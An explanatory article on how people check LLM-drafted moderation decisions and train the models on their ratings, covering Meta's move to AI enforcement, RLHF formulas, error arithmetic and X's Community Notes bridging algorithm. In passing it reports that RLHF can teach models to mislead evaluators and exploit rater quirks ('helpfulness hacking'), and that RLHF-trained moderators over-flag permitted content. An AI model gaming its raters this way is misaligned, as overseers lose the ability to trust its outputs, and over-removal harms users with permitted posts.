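# Human raters and reviewers of machine-drafted content moderation

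## How people check machine-drafted moderation and train the machine

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, takes down, or marks with a label or a correcting note. Platforms have used software for part of this work for years. More recently they have turned to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which can read a written rule, apply it to a post and give reasons. Often the model first produces a *machine draft*, a proposed moderation decision, note or label that is not yet in force, and people then judge it.

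People do less of this judging than they used to. By the summer of 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had replaced half of its requests for human review with LLMs, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). It aimed to replace 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves the most complex decisions for people, including the final ruling on appeals against disabled accounts. This raises the question of whether such human checks reduce the number of wrong decisions or mostly exchange one kind for another.

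### One reported post

Suppose a user reports a post in which someone repeats a slur that a stranger shouted at them. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model first predicts whether the post is hate speech. A separate enforcement system then uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it, or send it to a human review team. Suppose the prediction is uncertain and the post goes to the review team.

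A post sent for human review joins a queue. Software ranks the queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, according to Meta's account of prioritisation. The software also looks for a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMs that summarise long comment threads for reviewers and draft explanations that cite the platform's policy. The reviewer may therefore see a proposed removal, a rule and a paragraph of reasons on opening the file.

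The reviewer sees that the author is quoting the slur to complain about it and overturns the draft, so the post stays up. Meta uses this decision, like every reviewer decision, to train its technology.

The person who gave that verdict acted as both a *final reviewer*, someone whose verdict determines whether a draft takes effect, and a *rater*, someone whose judgment of a draft is recorded as a score for use in training. Developers turn such scores into a *reward signal*, the number that they train a model to increase.

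Checking drafts and training the model can be separate jobs. A contractor may compare thousands of drafts that never go live, and an appeals reviewer may settle a case that no one feeds back into training. A rater's isolated mistake usually has little effect among thousands of other ratings, whereas a final reviewer's mistake directly affects somebody's post. But if raters share a habit, the model learns it and reproduces it in drafts they never see. When the same verdict both decides a case and trains the model, a reviewer who approves a wrong draft lets the error take effect and also teaches the model to produce more drafts like it. This could happen at Meta, whose LLMs learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise online. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using ratings for both purposes in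 Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors write and rate notes that add context to posts.

### Where the arrangement came from

When Facebook began reviewing content, users reported posts and staff looked at them one at a time. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, say the biggest change since then is the growing role of technology. This technology was largely classifiers, models that sort content into categories and can flag posts for human review. Developers needed thousands of hand-labelled examples to train one, and Kath and colleagues note that the older classifiers often missed sarcasm and coded insults.

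People who build datasets had meanwhile adopted a similar division of labour, called pre-annotation, in which a model suggests a label for each item and a human annotator accepts or corrects it. This saves time and money, but it also changes the errors that remain. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which errors after pre-annotation followed a pattern, while the errors of people working without suggestions were more random. Patterned errors are harder to remove because adding annotators does not average them away. They also make agreement between annotators, a common quality check, less reliable, because annotators who have all seen the same wrong suggestion may all accept it.

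With LLMs, people can also use the machine's labels to improve the written rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed that policy experts write a rule and use it to label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the rule and rewrite it. They repeat the comparison until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. It wanted people to keep monitoring the results and to concentrate on difficult edge cases.

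In OpenAI's proposal, the experts' labels are used both to test GPT-4 and to refine the policy. When the model disagrees with the experts, it is not necessarily wrong, since the disagreement may lead them to change the rule. OpenAI also suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model that could handle large volumes, in which case most of that model's training examples would not have been labeled by a person.

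### Training a model on ratings

Reinforcement learning means adjusting a model so that its outputs earn a higher score. In a board game the rules supply the score, but nobody can write a formula that scores explanations of why content was removed, so developers estimate the score from human judgments. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to pretrained language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended it to a general assistant.

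To collect ratings, developers show raters one input with several possible outputs and ask them to choose the best or rank them. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

**Fit a reward model.** A *reward model* is a second model that predicts the ratings. It gives each output $y$ for an input $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual assumption links scores to choices like this:

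$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' choices probable.

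The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore rank drafts, but no score marks a draft as correct. If two drafts both misread the quoted slur, one still ranks above the other.

**Train the drafting model.** The model now produces drafts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the objective in this form, apart from the choice of letters:

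$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

- $x$ is an input, such as a reported post together with the rule, and $D$ is the collection from which inputs come.
- $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces draft $y$ for input $x$.
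- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken over inputs and over the drafts that the model produces for them.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, that is, the predicted rating.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage.
- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if they have not moved.
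- $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

For a single draft, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. A draft that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start therefore has a penalty of about $2.3\beta$, and the change is worthwhile only if the gain in predicted rating is larger.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for drafts similar to those that raters judged. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards odd drafts that the reward model overrates. People don't read most of what the model writes during this stage. In InstructGPT's last stage, for example, the 31,000 prompts had no human labels, and the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments.

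Staying close to the starting point does not correct errors in the ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves it, and what score the training process assigns to it. RLHF directly raises the score, and it raises correctness only to the extent that the three move together. For the same reason, a rise in approval is weak evidence of correctness when the people approving the outputs also supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in their labelling. A platform takes this risk when it uses the same pool of people to train and evaluate its moderation model.

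Training for moderation does not always follow the standard recipe. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models on yes-or-no policy decisions. They set $\beta$ to zero because their models did better without the penalty. Their simplest reward checked whether the model's final answer matched the correct label, so it needed no learned score of human preference. Because only the label earned reward, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained almost nothing before a bare "true" or "false". The team then added rewards for reasoning that met written criteria. This result matters to a final reviewer who checks a draft by reading its reasons, because a model trained on labels alone may give the reviewer very little to check.

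### What counts as an error

A yes-or-no removal decision can mistakenly take down a post that the rules permit (a *false removal*) or leave up a post that breaks them (a *missed violation*). A model typically gives a probability of violation, and the platform removes posts above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also takes down more permitted posts.

Even before anyone sets a threshold, models also differ in whether they flag too much or too little. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison in which models trained only to follow instructions tended to label too little content as abusive, while models trained with RLHF labelled too much. The researchers who ran the comparison attributed the excess to safety training that rewards caution. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which way a model errs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLM moderators,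 demonstrates this with two models that err in opposite directions.

The reviewer adds a further pair of errors. *Undercorrection* means accepting a wrong machine draft, and *overcorrection* means overturning a correct one. Beck and colleagues measure undercorrection as a share of the wrong drafts and overcorrection as a share of the right ones. Either can end in a false removal or a missed violation, depending on what the model proposed:

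| Machine draft | What the rules require | If the reviewer accepts | If the reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Remove | Correct | Missed violation (overcorrection) |
| Remove | Keep | False removal (undercorrection) | Correct |
| Keep | Keep | Correct | False removal (overcorrection) |
| Keep | Remove | Missed violation (undercorrection) | Correct |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a reference answer, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows where the reference came from. Beck and colleagues could use expert labels for a task with objective answers, reading emissions figures from company reports. In the Meta training experiments, policy makers defined the standard by labelling a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers, after about two months of training, then added a few hundred labels a week. For deployment decisions, Meta compares its models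 with its most experienced reviewers.

Meta says its newest systems make 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no account of what counted as an error in those tests or which languages they covered. If the tests treated experienced reviewers' verdicts as correct, a mistake shared by the model and those reviewers would count as a correct answer, and a case that only the model got right would count as an error.

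People who understand a task well still disagree about it. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Those were judgments of quality, and reviewers should agree more often when they apply a clear rule, such as one about nudity. But it is often unclear whether a message is abusive. Kath and colleagues cite work in which annotators with different psychological traits differed systematically over which messages were harmful. Such disagreement limits how precisely a model's error rate can be measured. If equally qualified reviewers disagree on 5% of posts, no single reviewer's verdicts can establish that a model errs on 2%.

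Some rules have a deeper problem than noisy labels, because there may be no settled answer to use as the reference label. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats which content is "appropriate" as a matter of company policy and public debate. Writing the rules down does not solve the problem. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that an LLM works from past language, while the meaning of a rule depends on how a community speaks now. For example, a group may have reclaimed the slur in the reported post since the model's training data was collected.

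A platform can still settle such cases by procedure, for instance by letting a vote or a senior reviewer decide. But if the final verdict is also the reference answer, the final reviewer always counts as correct, so there is no independent measure of error. Anyone who wants to know whether the review helped needs a standard from outside the review.

### The error rate after review

Assume now that a reference answer exists. Let $e$ be the share of machine drafts that are wrong. The reviewer fixes a share $c$ of the wrong drafts and spoils a share $o$ of the right ones, so $o$ is the overcorrection rate and $1-c$ is the undercorrection rate. Wrong drafts that survive make up $e(1-c)$ of all decisions. Right drafts make up $1-e$ of the total, and the reviewer turns $o(1-e)$ into new errors. The error rate after review is therefore

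$$e(1-c) + o(1-e)$$

This is lower than $e$ only if $ce > o(1-e)$, that is, if the reviewer fixes more drafts than they spoil. For a yes-or-no decision, overturning a wrong draft always produces the right answer. But a reviewer can replace one wrong note with another, so for notes $c$ should count only successful corrections.

Take a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong drafts, and 10,000 drafts in each case:

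| Wrong drafts ($e$) | Overcorrection rate ($o$) | Errors before | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 | 10.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 | 3.16% |

The reviewers in the first and last rows both catch 40% of wrong drafts and overturn 2% of right ones. But the model in the last row makes fewer errors, so the reviewer has only 200 wrong drafts to catch and 9,800 correct ones that they could wrongly overturn. Rearranging the condition gives the break-even error rate, $e = o/(c+o)$, which is about 4.8% for this reviewer. Below that rate, review does more harm than good. If the model errs 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its mistakes must overturn fewer than about one in 120 correct drafts for the review to help.

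The formula assumes that $c$ and $o$ are fixed, but in practice they probably vary. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong draft may stop looking for errors. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The relevant $e$ is the error rate among the drafts people see, which can be well above the overall rate if the platform sends them only the model's low-confidence drafts.

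The total number of errors can also stay the same while the mix of errors changes greatly. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 posts break the rules. The model misses 800 of them and wrongly proposes to remove 200 permitted posts, so 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who leans towards removal catches 400 of the missed violations but accepts all 200 wrongful removals, and also takes down 400 permitted posts the model had rightly left up. In the formula, $e$ is 10%, $c$ is 40% and $o$ is about 4.4%.

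| | Missed violations | False removals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| After review | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

An *error shift* like this one changes which errors occur, or who bears them, without reducing their total number. Accuracy is 90% before and after, but half as many violations are missed, which benefits the people those posts would have hurt, and three times as many users lose a post that broke no rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each type of error matters. The weighted total falls from 1,800 to 1,400 if a missed violation counts double, but rises from 1,200 to 1,600 if a false removal does.

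## Three views of what the human check is worth

The people who build, study and work in these systems disagree about what human review achieves. The team behind Community Notes holds that models may write any number of notes, as long as people decide which ones readers see. Some fact-checkers and journalists who follow the system doubt that this approval proves much. Meta has concluded that models should decide most cases alone and that people should take only the hard ones.

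### Machines may draft if people decide

Li and colleagues set out this position in their June 2025 proposal. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X, including Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Professional fact-checking is slow and covers few posts, and a large part of the public does not trust it.
2. People trust a community note because of who evaluated it, whoever wrote it. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.
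3. Models can research and write notes much faster than volunteers, so they can reach obscure misleading claims that no volunteer gets round to.
4. Ratings also teach a model what a helpful note looks like, through what the authors call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

Therefore models and people should submit notes to a single pool, and only people should rate them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about trust. That claim is more plausible for Community Notes than for a newspaper, because contributors do not write under their own names and readers never had an author's reputation to rely on. Those readers lose little when a model replaces an unknown volunteer, if the same people still vote. But Li and colleagues wrote a proposal and research agenda, and they did not test whether readers see it that way.

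Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 that had already given the claim about speed some support. In that work, an automated pipeline, under certain circumstances, produced notes of similar quality to human ones in a fraction of the time. Li and colleagues still want human writers because people do better with breaking news, when facts are scarce and keep changing, and with niche subjects they happen to know well. People also have a better sense of how readers will take a post. Volunteers have found uses for notes that X did not plan, such as flagging scams or crediting the original creator of a copied post. Li and colleagues expect the best notes to win if human and automated writers compete for the same raters.

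Raters can already attach tags such as "Incorrect information" to their votes. Li and colleagues suggest adding free-text comments, which a model could use to revise its note at once. Li and colleagues also think that models may adapt to criticism more consistently than human writers do.

This argument concerns trust and legitimacy, and a community can trust a procedure that sometimes approves false notes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to earn high ratings might learn "helpfulness hacking", their term for writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that raters will not keep up with the volume, that volunteers will lose interest in writing notes, and that machine-written notes will converge on the same inoffensive style.

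Li and colleagues propose two remedies for the strain on raters. One is a debate in which one model attacks a note's sources and logic while another defends it, so that the rater can judge an argument instead of researching the subject from scratch. The other is to reuse approved notes on similar posts, so that one set of ratings can cover several posts. Both would save effort but put more machine work between the rater and the evidence. In the debate, the rater relies on models to find the flaws in a model's note, and Li and colleagues admit that the debating models could make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. When a note is reused, raters have approved it for the original post, but software decides that it fits the new one.

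### Approval is a weak check

Different critics make different parts of the case against relying on approval, and not all of them would accept the whole. To check a note properly, a rater has to open its sources and compare them with the post, which may take many minutes, while judging whether the note sounds right takes seconds. Unpaid volunteers have little reason to do the full check, and paid reviewers with full queues are under pressure to skip it, so many verdicts will record an impression. Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right, so an impression is weaker evidence of accuracy for a model's note than for a volunteer's. Someone who can submit thousands of notes also largely decides which posts the raters consider. If these premises are right, approval shows that a draft appealed to the people who saw it, and a platform should not treat it as evidence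 that the draft is correct.

Professional fact-checkers supply some of these premises. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them, all from member organisations of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for non-partisanship and open methods. One interviewee called community-based checking "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Participants complained that outsiders cannot tell who writes notes, who rates them or what standards they apply. They thought low entry requirements let a "loud minority" shape what counts as helpful, and several said users flag posts more out of political loyalty than concern for accuracy. They also expected unpaid volunteers to stop contributing over time.

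The interviewees worried about AI note writers because, when using AI themselves, they had seen it invent sources and produce fluent but misleading text. They were also concerned that companies build these systems in one part of the world and deploy them everywhere, so a model may misread a claim whose meaning depends on local politics. Still, they reported using AI to transcribe, summarise and search for evidence, and they thought it could draft notes or combine several contributors' attempts into one. Many wanted it to assist people and never to publish without human oversight.

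X's system already formally meets that last demand, since raters must approve every AI-written note before readers see it. The fact-checkers' disagreement with Li and colleagues is therefore largely about which people should do the checking. Participants thought that volunteers were well suited to quick corrections of low-stakes claims, but that trained professionals were essential for contentious ones. Bozkurt and colleagues propose a tiered system based on the interviews. AI sorts the posts and decides how each should be handled, community contributors quickly add notes with AI's help, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes claims. Contributors could also pass a claim up to the professionals.

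The interviewees also said that X's requirement of agreement across viewpoints delays or blocks notes, especially on polarising subjects. Bozkurt and colleagues connect this with a 2024 study by Chuai and others, which found that notes did not significantly reduce engagement with misleading posts, possibly because the notes appeared after the posts had mostly spread. The check can be hard to pass and still be weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a true note about an election may never get enough votes from both sides, while a well-written but mistaken note about a doctored photograph can pass because it offends nobody.

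Interviews can explain why professionals distrust a system, but they cannot measure how often it goes wrong. These professionals also have a stake in the matter, because Meta has replaced its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, a shift that Bozkurt and colleagues say affects fact-checkers' authority and future relevance. The interviews are also slightly dated. The journal received the article in January 2026, and by that spring bots were writing a much larger share of the notes.

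X began accepting automated contributors in July 2025. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, analyzed X's public data and found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes X showed to readers in the first three weeks of May 2026, an average of about one note in sixteen for each account. Indicator describes their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and found that the bots' languages and topics reflect how their operators set them up.

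Raters have limited power over this because they can only vote for or reject notes that already exist. If none of the eight bots works in Tamil, for example, misleading posts in Tamil get fewer notes. The error rate from the previous section does not measure this gap because it counts only drafts, so accuracy among the drafts could rise while uncorrected posts pile up in particular languages. Volunteers could fill the gap, as Li and colleagues hope, but only if they keep writing. Concentration also makes errors more alike. If one volunteer misunderstands a type of vaccine statistic, the mistake affects a few notes, but a bot that misunderstands it may repeat the mistake every time the subject comes up.

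Coleman told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of them on X. He added that heavy users of Community Notes appreciate the AI contributors and have requested features for them, which X has built. The growing number gives his claim some support, because each of those notes had to win over raters who usually disagree. But the number of notes shown also depends on how many a contributor submits. A bot that submits 1,000 notes and gets 5% of them approved has 50 on display, while a volunteer who submits ten and gets 40% approved has four. The bot has far more notes on display even though raters rejected or ignored 95% of its submissions. Coleman's reply also assumes that approval measures a note's value, which is disputed.

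The 50.3% figure shows that a handful of people now have a large influence over which posts get corrected, in a system that X set up to broaden the range of voices. It does not show that the notes are bad, since eight careful operators might well produce more accurate notes than thousands of hurried volunteers.

### Models decide most cases, people the hard ones

Both of those positions assume that a person should approve each draft. Meta has been moving away from that assumption. Its case, pieced together from its 2026 statements, is this:

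1. On many kinds of content, the newest models enforce the rules more accurately than human reviewers, and Meta will switch only where tests show this consistently.
2. Models can work at any volume and in far more languages, and they are better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material and to scammers who keep changing tactics.
3. People are better at complex decisions with serious consequences, and at writing the rules and testing the models.

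Therefore models should take over routine enforcement, and human attention should go to the cases and tasks that need it.

The break-even calculation in the previous section strengthens this argument. If a model's error rate is below the break-even point, having a person review every case costs money, exposes reviewers to disturbing images and also produces more mistakes.

Meta (2026) announced the plan in March and reported results from early tests. The new systems caught twice as much content offering adult sexual services as Meta's review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had previously caught. User reports of impersonation fell by over 80% for the most-impersonated celebrities, and views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas coverage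 was previously limited to about 80 languages.

Only the result about sexual solicitation compares both kinds of error with human performance. The others show that the systems catch or deter abuse, which matters to the people scammers target, but they don't measure how many decisions were wrong. For example, we can't tell from a fall in reports of fake celebrities how many fan pages or people who share a celebrity's name lost their accounts.

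Meta said it would deploy the systems over the next few years, as each proved consistently better than current methods. It would rely less on outside vendors, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies as companies like Accenture. People would keep a key role in reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts.

The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, conditionally welcomed the plan within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, said the plan could help protect legitimate speech, explain decisions to users and spare reviewers the worst material. They also called for regular audits of how the models perform and for independent oversight, whether people or models do the moderating.

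In June the Financial Times reported that models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. Accounts of the report disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025, and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* in 2026. If it happened in 2026, half the requests moved within about six months, which is quick for a transition that Meta said in March would take years. If it happened in 2025, Meta replaced much of the human review before it publicly set out its conditions for doing so.

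The Financial Times's sources expected the shift to save billions of dollars a year while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Contractors were already losing their jobs. Meta denied that cost was the motive and repeated that it would deploy the systems only once it was sure they consistently beat its existing methods, according to UDN's *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*. The Decoder reports that Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation. One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly reduced their reach, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

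### What Meta's two figures can support

Meta answers such criticism with its test results, in which its system made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. If "errors" here means wrongful removals, the combination is impressive. Lowering the removal threshold alone would catch more violations but also cause more wrongful removals, so improving both figures would be a real reduction in errors.

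Meta has published little about how it got the numbers. In June they came from preliminary tests conducted since March, according to Ekonomichna Pravda. In November Meta gave The Guardian the same two figures and attributed them to "the latest tests", in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Either five more months of testing and a change of model left both figures unchanged, or Meta was repeating an older result. Meta's published general description of its testing, which compares results against experienced reviewers, dates from March and mentions neither figure.

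The number of errors a relative reduction prevents also depends on the starting error rate. A 13% reduction lowers an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, which would prevent 13,000 errors over a million decisions. The same reduction lowers a rate of 2% to 1.74%, which would prevent 2,600.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. This does not supply the missing rate, because it is a share of everything that users posted, most of which no reviewer sees. Users posted hundreds of billions of items in that quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. A user whose post Meta has removed cannot work out from this figure how likely it is that the removal was a mistake.

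The same document shows how much such measurements depend on the labellers. The estimated share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the sample. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If similar models both remove posts and estimate what is left, violations that all of them miss will be counted neither as removed nor as remaining.

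### What the employees objected to

On 25 November the Guardian published accounts from several anonymous Meta employees, who said the models misunderstood context, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They described "skeleton teams" of moderators. Infobae reports that some teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, while Harrison Dupré reports that they kept between half and two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Meta denied any political bias, cited its two figures and said users could appeal.

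The employees' claims and Meta's figures may both be true. Infobae reports their argument that a model works so much faster than a person that each fault reaches more users. The arithmetic supports them. A system with a 13% lower error rate makes more errors in total once it handles about 15% more decisions. An average can also hide a group for whom things have got worse, as in this invented example:

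| | Share of decisions | Reviewers' error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the model handles well | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Other languages | 20% | 10% | 11.5% |
| All decisions | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The model makes 13% fewer errors overall, but it errs more often than before in a fifth of cases. Meta could settle the matter by publishing error rates for each language. It claims to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure does not show how accurate the models are in each one.

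Figures from outside the company are suggestive at best. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, Infobae reports. The group can count only the cases it manages to record, so the rise may reflect more wrongful removals or simply more people having heard of the group, and nobody has shown that a model caused each one. The models' effect is even harder to isolate because Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce in May, according to Arise News, citing a Reuters investigation. Some of the disorder that employees describe could come from having fewer people to fix things.

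Much of what the employees said concerns nuanced decisions, which Meta also wants people to keep making. One called human reviewers essential for them. Their complaint is that the company has cut so deeply that users with difficult cases can no longer reach anyone. Appeals are supposed to catch the cases that a model wrongly treats as easy, such as a post that quotes a slur in order to complain about it. If users can't reach a person by appealing, models decide nearly all cases instead of most. Repro Uncensored knew of an appeal in 296 incidents but could document a response in only 98, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of those responses. In June the Oversight Board recommended more effective appeals over disabled accounts, with human review of the difficult ones.

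### Where the views part

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions that experiments and field data can help to answer.

1. Does feedback improve the drafts? Li and colleagues need it to, because ratings that make the next note better are half of what they promise. If training on ratings mainly makes notes more agreeable, the human votes do less good than they appear to, and they may make later errors harder to spot.

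2. Does approval track accuracy? X's system depends on raters with different politics favouring notes that are also true. The critics expect style and familiarity to count for more. A moderate link might be enough for low-stakes corrections and far too weak for a disputed medical claim.

3. Do reviewers catch the errors in drafts put in front of them? A crowd can prefer accurate notes on average while each reviewer, faced with a single confident suggestion, lets most mistakes through. That would undermine any arrangement in which one person signs off on a machine's decision, including the difficult cases that Meta reserves for people if those reviewers see a model's proposal first.

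4. Do people add anything to a model that is already more accurate than they are? They can if they make different mistakes and can tell when to overrule it. Researchers call the result *complementarity*, meaning that people and the model together are more accurate than either alone. Meta's plan assumes that this happens mainly in hard cases, and that the company can tell in advance which cases those are.

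## How raters' verdicts become a training signal

Contributors to Community Notes rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". These votes must be combined into a number before a model can learn from them, and the method used shapes what the model learns to write. In its first year, X's system, then called Birdwatch, used majority rule, under which the political camp with more raters can decide which notes appear. The *bridging algorithm* replaced it in early March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026) and is meant to remove that advantage.

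### The bridging algorithm

X counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then searches for the values that best predict every rating with this formula:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$.
- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. It is the same for every rating.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. A generous rater has a high value.
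- $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
- $i_n$ is the *helpfulness score*, the part of a note's ratings that the raters' leniency and viewpoints do not explain.

The algorithm places raters on a scale using only their ratings, with people who judge the same notes alike close together. The scale roughly matches the political left and right, even though the algorithm is given no data on how raters vote in elections.

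Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and that every rater sits at either $+1$ or $-1$. Note A gets an average of 0.7 from both sides. Viewpoint explains nothing here, so $f_n$ is zero and $i_n$ is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. Note B gets an average of 0.95 from 80 raters on one side and 0.05 from 20 raters on the other. The two averages give two equations:

$$0.95 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n \qquad\qquad 0.05 = 0.2 + i_n - f_n$$

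Adding them gives $1.0 = 0.4 + 2i_n$, so $i_n$ is 0.3, and $f_n$ is then 0.45.

| | Average from the +1 side | Average from the −1 side | Raw average | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 0.95 (80 raters) | 0.05 (20 raters) | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Note B has the higher raw average but the lower helpfulness score. According to *Community Notes by X*, a 2024 explainer, X shows a note when $i_n$ reaches 0.40, so Note A would appear and Note B would not. X stops showing a note if its score drops below 0.39. If enough raters attach the same negative tag to a note, the threshold rises to 0.50.

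By 2026, a note could clear the core model's threshold of 0.40 and still not appear, because it had to meet other conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists a requirement that $f_n$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a minimum number of net helpful ratings, filters on raters and tags, and further versions of the model for particular topics and groups.

In the example, $i_n$ is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus $\mu$. The size of each side doesn't affect it, as the designers intended. But the two sides don't have to like a note equally. A note that averages 0.95 on one side and 0.25 on the other has an $i_n$ of exactly 0.40 and an $f_n$ of 0.35, so it passes both tests even though most of one side probably rated it unhelpful. It might still fail the other conditions.

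### What happens when only one side votes

The example omits the algorithm's penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty's weight as 0.15 on $i_u$ and $i_n$ and 0.03 on the viewpoint terms. Omitting it hardly matters for Note B, because with 100 ratings from both sides and the raters' own values held fixed, the penalty moves $i_n$ by less than 0.001.

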